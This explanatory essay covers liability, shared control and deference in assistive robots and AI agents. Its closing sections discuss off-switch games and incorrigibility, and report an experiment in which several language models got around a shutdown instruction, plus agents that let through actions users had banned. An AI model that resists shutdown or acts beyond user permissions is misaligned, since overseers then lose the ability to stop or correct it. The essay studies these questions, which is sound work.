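In the European Union, many claims against makers will depend on Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (2024). The claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

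A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider the specific needs of its intended users, so an interface for people with tremor has to work despite tremor. The rules on proof could help people whose devices misread them, such as the wearer of a prosthetic leg who can't easily show why it switched to the wrong mode. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The court must then presume the defect unless the maker rebuts this. A court must also presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence it has to disclose.

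Bodily injury counts whether or not the machine moved. If the girl had burned her hand on the plug, her claim would not have failed under such a rule for lack of a moving part, but it might have failed because the directive does not treat information as a product. The content of an e-book, for example, is not covered. A maker could argue that the dare was only content from a website. The family could reply that the software had selected it and read it to a child, and that the directive requires courts to consider how children foreseeably behave.

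The family's argument seems stronger, because an e-book gives every reader the same text. It should be stronger still for a captioning program or an image describer, since producing captions or descriptions is the software's main function. But the directive doesn't explicitly define the boundary between software and information, so courts will have to decide.

Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general health and could require treatment. A phobia that follows a fall might qualify, as might depression that follows a false message, even without a physical injury. The man with soup on his face would probably get no compensation for his embarrassment. Even this limited right is new in some countries. According to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*, Irish law has traditionally allowed little recovery for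 psychological harm alone. As *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) describes it, India's Consumer Protection Act is narrower, covering emotional distress only when it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property.

The law still compensates people more readily for physical damage than for lost data. If a robot arm knocks a laptop off a table, its owner can claim for it even if she uses it partly for work. But if a software agent deletes files on the laptop, she can claim only for those she uses purely privately. Her claim can include the cost of recovering them, though there may be no loss to claim for if a free backup exists. The directive gives the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason for the stricter rule on data.

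Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability under the directive by themselves. The journalist whose agent bought unwanted eggs and the couple whose conversation Alexa sent to an employee would have to rely on other law. The directive also doesn't list loss of reputation or the end of a friendship as damage, so the woman misquoted to her sister would have no claim unless she became ill.

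Some users may have no maker to claim from. The directive exempts free, open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. It also exempts a manufacturer who never put the product on the market or into service, which may exempt some research prototypes. A maker can also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for certain products.

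Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a product may be defective in its manufacture, its design, or its instructions or warnings, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). A prosthetic leg that was built correctly and works as designed has no manufacturing defect even if it misreads its wearer, so the wearer would have to challenge the design or the warnings. The European Union instead uses one general test of safety, under which a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that "captions may contain errors" would not be enough to protect a maker whose captioning software showed a dose that no one had said.

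EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. Claims outside product liability therefore depend largely on national law, and two neighbouring countries could treat the same false sentence differently.

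### Records that could settle the dispute

Better incident reports could show whether movement itself makes errors more harmful. They would have to cover physical and non-physical systems in the same way and include near misses. Each report would need to record what the user intended, what the system did, how long the error went unnoticed, what happened as a result and how far the person recovered.

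Existing databases often record these facts unclearly. The AI Incident Database's entry for *children using Alexa* lists the penny challenge under "Incidents Harmed By", although the girl was unharmed. Kumar and colleagues separate real harm from demonstrated weaknesses, which would prevent that confusion, but they left financial losses out of their main analysis because too few sources reported them. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely document consistently whether an agent needed approval or how far it could act.

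Even perfect reports of harm would not give a rate without a record of how much people used each system. Harrell rated nearly every sentence from his speech BCI over thousands of hours, so such a record is possible. A feeding arm could keep a similar log, with its user marking each unwanted movement, whether or not it hurt him.

With enough of these logs, researchers could compare physical and non-physical errors that were equally hard to notice and left users equally little time to react. If devices that move still did more serious and lasting harm per hour of use, that would be good evidence that movement itself matters. If the difference disappeared, designers would do better to give users more time and a way to undo mistakes, whether the system moves an arm or sends a message.

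Such logs could also be used against the people they are meant to protect. In an Ohio arson case that Chandler and colleagues describe, police obtained the data from a man's pacemaker, and the court refused to exclude it. A speech BCI could hold far more revealing records. But a user who keeps no logs for privacy may find it hard to prove that the decoder, not she, chose the word that led to her carer losing his job.

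## Whether the system should correct its user's commands or follow them

A robot arm may bring a woman her cup when she wants her pills. Its designer has to decide in advance how much her push on the joystick counts when it conflicts with the system's estimate of what she wants. Researchers in shared control tend to favour correcting her, because a shaky push is a poor guide to her intention. Disability scholars and many users reply that correction can turn into overruling a disabled person for her own good, and that moving the arm herself has value even if she does it slowly.

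### Blending two commands into one

A common way to share control is to mix the two commands, and *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) shows that it is still in use. The simplest formula is:

u = (1 − α)u_user + αu_system

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, u_user is the user's command, and u_system is the command the system would send on its own. The weight α ranges from 0, where the arm simply follows the joystick, to 1, where the joystick has no effect. Designers usually make α increase with the system's confidence in its estimate of the user's goal.

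Suppose the pills are on the right of the woman with the tremor and the cup is on her left. Full speed to the right is +1 and full speed to the left is −1. She pushes towards the pills, so her command is +1. The system gives the cup a probability of 0.63, so its command is −1, and it uses that probability as α:

u = 0.37 × (+1) + 0.63 × (−1) = −0.26

The arm moves left at about a quarter of full speed, away from the pills. She can't override the system by pushing harder, because the joystick is already at its limit. Whenever α is above 0.5, a full-strength command from the system outweighs hers.

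The outcome depends on how the designer turns an estimate into α. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes systems that use the arm's nearness to the inferred goal and others that compare the probabilities of several goals. With the same woman and the same push, these choices send the arm in different directions:

| How the designer sets α | α | Movement |
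|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest goal | 0.63 | −0.26, towards the cup |
| Its lead over the other goal | 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 | +0.48, towards the pills |
| Nearness to the cup, at 10 cm, with help starting at 40 cm | 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 | −0.50, towards the cup |

Nearness is a risky measure here because the error reinforces itself. As the arm drifts towards the cup, α rises, her push counts for less, and the arm drifts faster. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) objects that distance ignores what the user has done so far. It also warns that one goal can look much better than the others on the list and still be wrong. The most likely goal on the list will always be wrong if the one she wants is missing.

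Some errors don't last. By the earlier arithmetic, a second shaky push would make the pills the likelier goal, and both commands would then point right. The error would last longer if she had first pushed clearly towards the cup and then remembered her pills. If that first push was nine times as likely from someone who wanted the cup as from someone who wanted the pills, the odds on the cup would now be 36 to 1, and she would need five shaky pushes to make the pills the likelier goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes such changes of mind in its user study, where a sound tells participants to switch goals partway through a reach.

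A designer could instead treat disagreement as a reason to give the user more control. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots by stepping in when they go wrong, does this when the human's command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when the human pushes hard. A system following that rule would probably get the woman her pills, but it would also act on the spasm that turned a wheelchair towards the road, because a spasm is a hard push in an unexpected direction. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes the difficulty as finding a rule that is neither too "timid" nor too "aggressive" when the confidence estimate is noisy.

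Blending the two commands can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the system chose. If a wheelchair is heading for a lamppost and its driver steers left while the system steers right, an even blend sends it straight into the post. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) credits this objection to Peter Trautman, who pointed out that two sound decisions can combine into a disastrous one if nothing checks the result. Trautman proposed a probabilistic method instead. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), this method reduces to the linear formula when simplified, and other researchers have since applied it to wheelchairs.

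### Why correct the user at all

Those who favour correction can answer that the joystick reading differs from what the woman wants. It includes her tremor and leaves out anything a two-axis stick can't express. An arm that follows it exactly is controlled by her tremor and the joystick's limits as much as by her intentions. On this view, an arm that filters out the tremor does more of what she wants.

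A robot arm that follows every command also takes a lot of time and effort to use. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that switching between control modes takes up 17.4% of task time. It also cites an expert user who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Javdani and colleagues cite interviews which found that people who own such arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. A robot arm that obeys a man perfectly gives him little control over his meals if his carer still feeds him.

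The argument for correcting commands gets stronger as the signal gets worse. Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007), in *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, had two able-bodied people steer a simulated wheelchair left, right and forward with brain signals recorded through the scalp. On the first day, the decoder's top-rated command was the intended one 57% of the time for one driver and 47% for the other. To filter out mistakes, a controller multiplied the decoder's probability for each command by a second probability, based on where a laser scanner found open space. A turn into a wall scored zero, so the wheelchair would not make that turn however clear the brain signal was.

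The filter raised the share of correct movements when the brain signal was poor, but sometimes lowered it when the signal was unusually good. It also assumed that the driver wanted to keep moving smoothly forward. If the driver turned towards a wall to read a noticeboard, the controller would treat the command as a decoding error.

Later, in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) had able-bodied volunteers look at where they wanted a robot arm to go and imagine pushing it there. Their gaze set the arm's direction and their brain activity set its speed. The system continuously blended these commands with its own plan for avoiding obstacles, which significantly reduced failures, time and effort compared with no assistance.

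These are old systems, and decoders have improved since. If the pattern that Vanacker and colleagues found holds generally, better decoding weakens the case for correction, because a clear signal leaves fewer errors to remove and a filter can still spoil a good command. Better decoding doesn't solve the problem of steering an arm with many joints through a two-axis joystick, because even a user with a perfectly steady hand has to switch modes.

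### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending in its usual form has to settle on one goal before it can help. The method that Javdani and colleagues proposed in 2015 looks for a movement that is useful whichever goal the user has. For each movement the arm could make, it estimates the cost that would remain under each goal and weights it by that goal's probability:

expected cost = P(cup) × cost if she wants the cup + P(pills) × cost if she wants the pills

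The arm makes the movement with the lowest expected cost, then recalculates after her next input. An exact solution would have to account for everything the system might learn from her later pushes, which takes too much computation. The method therefore assumes that her goal will become known after the next step, a shortcut called hindsight optimisation. Its weakness is that the arm never moves just to find out what she wants. Javdani and colleagues think this matters little when the user is steering all the time anyway, and that an arm that kept making such moves would be annoying.

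Suppose the cup and the pills are 20 centimetres apart, the gripper starts 40 centimetres back from their midpoint, and the aim is to minimise the average distance left to travel. If the arm moves 20 centimetres straight ahead, it is 22.4 centimetres from both objects. If it moves 20 centimetres directly towards the cup, it is 21.2 centimetres from the cup and 25.4 from the pills. If the probability is 0.63 that the user wants the cup and 0.37 that they want the pills, heading for the cup leaves an average of 22.8 centimetres, so going straight ahead is better. If the probability of the cup were 0.9, the average would fall to 21.6 centimetres and heading for the cup would be better.

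The arm can move straight ahead for nearly half the distance without committing to a target. It can also turn its wrist into position for grasping, which may be the hardest part to do with a joystick.

This advantage disappears once the gripper is directly between the two objects, because every movement towards one is a movement away from the other. The system can still override the woman's push less than the blend that took her to her cup. In the 2015 version, it adds its help to her push, and the help grows with the lead of one goal over the other. If help at full confidence were as strong as her hardest push, a lead of 0.26 for the cup would reduce that push towards the pills to 1 − 0.26 = +0.74, and the arm would still go to the pills.

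Javdani and colleagues tested the method on a feeding task in 2017. They recruited 23 able-bodied people and excluded one who didn't understand the instructions. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three modes to line up a fork on a robot arm with one of three bites of food. The robot then speared the bite and served it. Each person tried the joystick alone, blending, planning over all three bites, and a fully automatic mode in which the robot chose the bite.

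Blending gave no help 69% of the time. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and by then participants had already done the difficult part, turning the fork to point downwards. One complained that "most of the hard work was done by me". Blending was not detectably better than the joystick alone for success or speed. Planning over all the bites turned the fork at the start and brought it near the food. It beat both blending and the joystick on success and speed, and eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes when using it.

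Participants felt less in control with each step up in automation, from the joystick to blending to planning to the automatic mode, but they still ranked planning above blending. In the 2015 experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects and preferred blending to planning, though the preference was weak enough to be due to chance. One of them found planning faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". The tasks may explain the difference. Picking up a block with two joysticks is fairly easy, so help saves little effort, while aiming a fork through three control modes is hard enough that people welcome help.

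The feeding test also exposed a fault that better guessing about goals wouldn't fix. When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, some participants tried to nudge the fork into place, and the planner kept moving it back. This could happen even when the system had correctly identified which bite the person wanted. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such struggles and reducing the help.

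### When correction becomes paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices against her will for her own good. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) argue in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* that disabled people often face paternalism based only on their disability. Other people assume they need help, press it on them, and dismiss their objections because they think disabled people don't really know what they need.

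Robots have no such motives, but their designers decide what counts as a benefit to the user. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use the term "robot-mediated" paternalism for cases where a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit someone who doesn't want the action or doesn't know its purpose. One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair, which can easily override a driver who depends on it to move.

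Designers make a judgment when they call part of a user's command "noise". People who walk can take the long way round a table, stop in a doorway or brush against a wall without explaining themselves. If a wheelchair smooths out the same movements, its designer has classed the user's way of moving as an error, probably without asking her. A prior built from her habits has a similar effect, because it makes the system less likely to follow a command that departs from her past choices.

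But the arm that takes her to the cup isn't paternalistic in the ordinary sense, because it would have gone to the pills if it had read her correctly. An arm that correctly inferred she wanted the pills, but withheld them because her next dose wasn't due, would be overruling her. The difference matters to a designer because better inference can fix a misreading but not a refusal. The two arms may look the same to the woman, since in both cases she pushes right while the arm goes left. If she can't switch the correction off, someone else has decided in advance that the machine's estimate takes priority over her command.

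Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a decision, for instance to keep a person with dementia safe. Their workshop paper sets out a framework and a planned checklist for designers. It identifies a wrong that a robot can do without injuring anyone, but it has no data from users, so it can't show how common that wrong is.

In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), continuous assistance significantly reduced drivers' sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, compared with no assistance. A second mode helped only where the task required precision and left the driver's natural variation alone elsewhere. It preserved more of the drivers' sense of agency than continuous assistance did, without compromising task performance. This suggests that part of the conflict between driver and system comes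 from correcting people when the task doesn't require precision.

Another compromise is to follow the user unless her command would lead to something unsafe. A system that only blocks collisions doesn't have to guess whether she wants the cup or the pills, so it can't misread her about that. But it also doesn't help her reach either one, so the man who needed 45 minutes for a piece of fruit would be just as slow. Javdani and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally rely on an input device that can control many movements at once, which many disabled users can't operate.

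### What wheelchair users did and what they preferred

Most of the experiments so far used able-bodied volunteers, who could have done the tasks by hand. Two recent studies tested robot arms with people who use power wheelchairs. An older trial of a wheelchair system called CARMEN appears in a summary table in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* by How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013).

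In a 2024 study by Styler and colleagues, ten people who had never used a robot arm made popcorn with one at a sports event for veterans. The task had six steps, from dispensing the kernels to putting the lid on the jug. In one round, they used only a joystick. In another, they steered the arm near an object, tapped a circle on a touchscreen, and let the software do the fine work.

In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system with twelve people. The tasks included drinking and a longer version of the popcorn task, which ended with the jug in the microwave. Participants attempted each task twice with each kind of control.

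| | Styler and colleagues, 2024 | Styler and colleagues, 2025 | CARMEN, from How and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 power wheelchair users | 12 power wheelchair users | 18 adults with physical or cognitive disabilities |
| Task | Making popcorn | Getting a drink; making popcorn | Driving a household course |
| Success | Grasped the lid at the first try: 30% by joystick, 90% with help | Opened the cabinet: 39% by joystick, 100% with help | Some failed with collision prevention alone; all finished with shared control |
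| Time or effort | 940 seconds and 165 mode switches by joystick; 328 seconds and 17 with help | Median workload for popcorn, out of 100: 50.4 by joystick, 24.6 with help | Shared control generally more efficient |
| Preference or reaction | 7 preferred the joystick, 3 preferred help on request | 6 preferred help, 5 the joystick, 1 had no preference | The most cognitively able "may have fought" the help |

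Seven of the ten participants in a 2024 study preferred to control a robotic arm with a joystick, even though this took ten minutes longer than preset automation and required almost ten times as many mode switches. The other three preferred an option that let them ask for help at any point, with a researcher moving the arm in place of the software.

When people explained their choice, they talked about independence and accomplishment. One said the arm wasn't their own hand, but "my hand is on the joystick". Another insisted the software could not have done it better. Several still liked automation as a backup for days when they were ill or stuck. In the third arrangement, seven people asked for help. Some couldn't see past the arm, one was tired, one had got the arm tangled, and one didn't want to spill the kernels.

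The sample may have leaned towards the joystick. People who travel to a wheelchair sports event are probably more competitive than average. The automated round also always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they used the joystick alone. They also had much better use of their arms than most people who own these devices. Their median score on a questionnaire about arm and hand function was 83 out of 128, compared with 5 for current owners. One participant remarked that a friend with a more severe injury might benefit more from the automation.

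The 2025 group was more evenly split, but the groups had ten and twelve people, so the difference between their results could easily be chance. Those who liked the help said it spared them thinking through every step, which mattered most when they were tired. Some who preferred the joystick wanted to "beat" the software, and several found the software too rigid. Their objection had some basis, since everyone who used the joystick to open the microwave succeeded, while 17% of the assisted attempts failed. In two of the failures, the user grew impatient and interrupted the arm as it lined itself up. In another, bright sunlight made it hard for the camera to read the printed marker on the microwave.

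Neither arm study tested blending, or any system that guesses what its user wants. The software acted only after the user tapped the screen, so it never overruled anybody, and being overruled can't explain the preference for the joystick. Users decided what the arm would do and when, which Maslen and Rainey call executory control. They gave up guidance control, which is control over the details, and which Maslen and Rainey expected to matter less for movement than for speech. It apparently mattered a good deal to about half the people in these studies.

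CARMEN did combine the driver's steering with its own at every moment, so it is more relevant to blending. Its result fits the pattern from the brain-controlled wheelchair, where correction helped most when the driver's commands were poor and could interfere when they were good. But "may have fought" is a guess about why the most able drivers gained less, and How and colleagues report it second-hand.

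Some users do prefer help. The same table describes Hephaestus, a wheelchair that steered around obstacles. Its disabled testers, three with cerebral palsy and one with post-polio syndrome, preferred the help although it made them slower and didn't prevent every collision. Some people evidently value assistance for reasons other than speed, as others do the joystick.

### Which disagreements better technology could settle

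If an arm always correctly identified what its user wanted, it would never mistake the pills for the cup or a spasm for a decision, and it would let her change her mind at once. Much of the researchers' dispute over α would disappear, because the system's command would always match her wish. Experiments can show whether real systems perform close enough to this ideal by measuring how often their estimate of the user's wish is wrong, how many pushes she needs to overturn it, and whether the help comes during the hard part of a task.

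Experiments could also show whether preferences last. Both studies of robot arms with wheelchair users lasted a few hours and involved beginners, for whom moving a robot arm was new and possibly fun. One participant in Styler and colleagues' study expected to prefer the automation once the novelty wore off, for example when getting a drink for a guest. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that much of the research on shared autonomy comes from laboratories, where failures have minor consequences, and that few systems have been used repeatedly at home.

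Even with a perfect arm, one person might want to pour her own kernels and another might just want the popcorn, and neither would be mistaken. Measuring the ten minutes that the automation saved cannot determine whether doing the job oneself is worth that time. A designer who treats the faster method as the better one makes that judgment for the user.

Whether a person needs to have control or only to feel that she has it is also a question of values. *Control Without Control* (2026) proposes robots that respond to a user's natural behaviour, so that she may feel in control without giving any explicit command. If that feeling is what matters, the design could be excellent for someone who finds a joystick exhausting. But the feeling could be misleading if what matters is her authority over the robot, since she might discover the limits of her control only when she tried to refuse something.

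Disputes about safety are partly about how well the system performs and partly about who should decide. Whether a wheelchair brakes in time is a question of performance. If the chair stops its driver from running into a pedestrian, she can't fairly call that paternalism, because it protects someone else. But if it prevents her from crossing a busy road alone, the risk it averts is mainly to her. A more accurate estimate of that risk would help her decide whether to cross, but it wouldn't establish that the chair should make the decision for her.

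The evidence supports giving users a say in how much correction they get, since people with similar disabilities, using the same arm on the same task, wanted different amounts. The woman with the tremor might choose strong correction in the evening, when her hand is worst, and none when she is cooking for friends. She would also need a way to cancel the correction that doesn't rely on the signal being corrected. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) tested such a trigger for a prosthetic hand. When the hand's automatic behaviour departs from what the user intends, the user makes a deliberate gesture that a motion sensor detects. Sensors detected a shoulder shrug and an elbow flap about equally well, but participants overwhelmingly preferred the elbow flap because it was more comfortable and less awkward in company. The woman would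 need a gesture that her tremor can't produce.

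## Whether the system should ask when it is unsure

A robotic arm that can't tell whether a woman wants her cup or her pills can ask her, rather than following her joystick or overriding it. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, has argued since 2016 that an assistant should be designed to treat its user's goal as unknown, learn about it from what she does, and accept her corrections.

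### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes assistance as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot starts with a probability for each preference she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to help her get coffee rather than seek coffee for itself.

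Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so if she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips. A robot that started with no information about her preferences would then estimate the value of a paperclip at 0.75 and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less to her on her own turn, but it is the better choice if the robot infers from it that she values the two about equally.

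Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games. In larger games, too, the human's best strategy involved teaching the robot. Someone whose hand shakes may not be able to make her movements more instructive, so a direct question may be the better way for a robotic arm to learn what she wants.

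### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a second game to study when a robot has a reason to let a human stop it. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off.

Suppose the arm is about to bring the cup. This is worth 10 to the woman if she wants the cup and −10 if she doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. With the earlier probabilities of 0.63 for the cup and 0.37 for the pills, the average results are:

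Act: 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × (−10) = 2.6

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 0 = 6.3

Waiting is better than acting by 3.7 because she stops the arm in exactly the cases where the cup would be unwelcome. An arm designed to benefit her therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected result.

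The proof needs a human who decides well. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child "a big red off switch", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Her judgement is as good as anyone's. But the arm receives her answer through a joystick or a decoder, which may garble it. If her answer arrives correctly with probability r, waiting is worth:

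0.63 × 10r − 0.37 × 10(1 − r) = 10r − 3.7

This is more than 2.6 only if r is above 0.63. If her answers are less reliable than the arm's own guess by the time they reach it, there is no reason for the arm to wait for them, no matter how sound her judgement is.

### When a question is worth its cost

The game treats waiting as free, but a question takes time and attention. Subtracting that cost gives a simple rule for an arm that would otherwise act. It should ask when:

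p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of asking. If p is 0.37, L is 10 and c is 1, then p times L is 3.7, which is greater than c, so the arm asks.

Now suppose the arm wrongly estimates p at 0.05. The product is 0.5, so it acts without asking. The true chance of error is still 0.37, so each skipped question saves 1 but causes an average harm of 3.7.

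The arm can avoid this with a rough estimate of p. It asks whenever its estimate is above c/L, here 0.1, so with a mistaken estimate of 0.2 it would still have asked. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If the pills were urgent and L were 100, the arm would ask even at an estimate of 0.05, unless it had also underestimated the urgency.

If a designer tried to make the arm safe by having it treat every decision as uncertain, it would ask about every spoonful and would hardly be an improvement on a carer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it more likely to defer but less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

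### Confident and wrong

The main objection to the Berkeley position is that a system can be uncertain about its user and still be wrong in ways its uncertainty doesn't cover. Researchers call this a misspecified model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

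This faulty robot doesn't know which preference the human has, but it prefers the risky action under both, so her orders can't change its choice. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. Half of the faulty robots, or 5% of all robots, cause a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No strategy of hers can make up for this, because the most she can gain is 2.

A designer might also leave out something the user cares about. Suppose the woman asks for her small cup because the large one is too heavy for her when full. If the arm's model contains only distance and habit, her order looks like a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that infer a person's preferences from her orders and then do what they calculate is best for her. If the model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, such a robot eventually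 does better than one that simply obeys. If the model is missing features, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient one. If the model has irrelevant extra features, the robot obeys more than it would with the correct model, which is a safer fault.

Even a sound model may not guarantee deference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain to learn what people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised themselves. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable its off switch, find out what it needs, and then decide.

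The arm may also have information the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) shows that private information can lead an AI to avoid being switched off even when the human is rational and both want the same result. For example, if the arm's camera shows that the pill box is empty and the woman can't see inside it, her answer would rest on less information than the arm has. The arm could tell her, but Garber et al. also found that allowing a limited amount of communication can make the AI defer less.

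Users can't always say which option they prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for users who can't rank two options, perhaps because they judge them by more than one standard. If the pills relieve the woman's pain but make her drowsy before a visit, asking "cup or pills?" may only leave her with a choice she hasn't been able to make.

### Guarding against a wrong model

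Carey's remedy is a stop command that the robot cannot refuse. In his example, the human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. The average payoff is 0.9, from 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest. VoiceGuard's spoken "stop" follows the same principle. The remedy fails if the robot can avoid situations where the command works. In Carey's model, a faulty robot that expects to be stopped takes another route to the same harmful result.

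Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect a bad model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself if it had heard only that order. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, should agree almost every time. Frequent disagreement suggests that its model lacks something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this did better than inference without a check when the model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't.

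Milli and colleagues apply the point to the kind of assistance Javdani and colleagues designed, which is built on the assumption that the robot should help. When the robot's model is wrong, it may be better to follow the user. However, the simulated person makes random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. A tremor that always pulls to the right isn't random, so a robotic arm could pass the simulated trial and still have learned to treat the tremor as a preference.

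Thorstad (2026) gives a more general reply in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, though he is concerned with AI that might cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that a request to stop is itself evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares at all about people's preferences should expect worse results if it carries on. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

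For the arm, this means a sharp push against its movement should raise its estimate of p. That estimate only has to rise from 0.05 to 0.1 before the arm asks, so the reply works well against moderate overconfidence. It doesn't work for Carey's sign error, where the robot updates its probabilities correctly and still prefers the wrong action, or for a wheelchair that treats its driver's pushes as tremor.

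### Whether language models notice that they are unsure

A language model doesn't usually keep an explicit probability for each goal its user might have. Whether it defers or asks depends on its training and the wording of its instructions. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

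When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models how to shut themselves down removed the behaviour. Thorstad takes this as a sign that the models had misunderstood what was wanted, since their first instruction was to complete the problems. That seems fair, but a person who communicates in two-word commands can't easily add a clarifying sentence.

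Asking requires a model to detect that it might be wrong. VoiceGuard does this for a phrase like "bring that", which plainly leaves the object unspecified, but less obvious gaps are harder to detect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites AmPermBench, a 2026 stress test in which automated permission systems failed to refer some actions to the user when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

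Yan also had Claude Sonnet 5 read descriptions of 120 software tools and label what each could do, such as spending money or deleting files. It matched the full set of human labels for 69% of the 100 tools it hadn't seen during setup, and the main label for 90%. The software was meant to consult the user whenever the model's confidence fell below 0.6, but confidence fell that low for only three of the 120 tools. In a simulation where the user had banned a type of action, the model let through 14% of the tools the ban should have stopped. Consulting the user at low confidence cut this to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

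Running the model repeatedly revealed more of its uncertainty. Yan chose ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and had the model label each one ten times. The model gave five of the difficult tools different action labels on different runs, but its labels for the clear ones never changed. A system could therefore ask the user whenever its answers disagree, though this wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

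The same model did better at a narrower task. Given the user's instructions and 18 proposed actions, it had to allow each action or refer it to the user. It referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the instructions, so noticing the problem wasn't the weak point here, though 18 actions are too few to establish a rate. The users then approved nearly half of the seven.

### Rules written in advance

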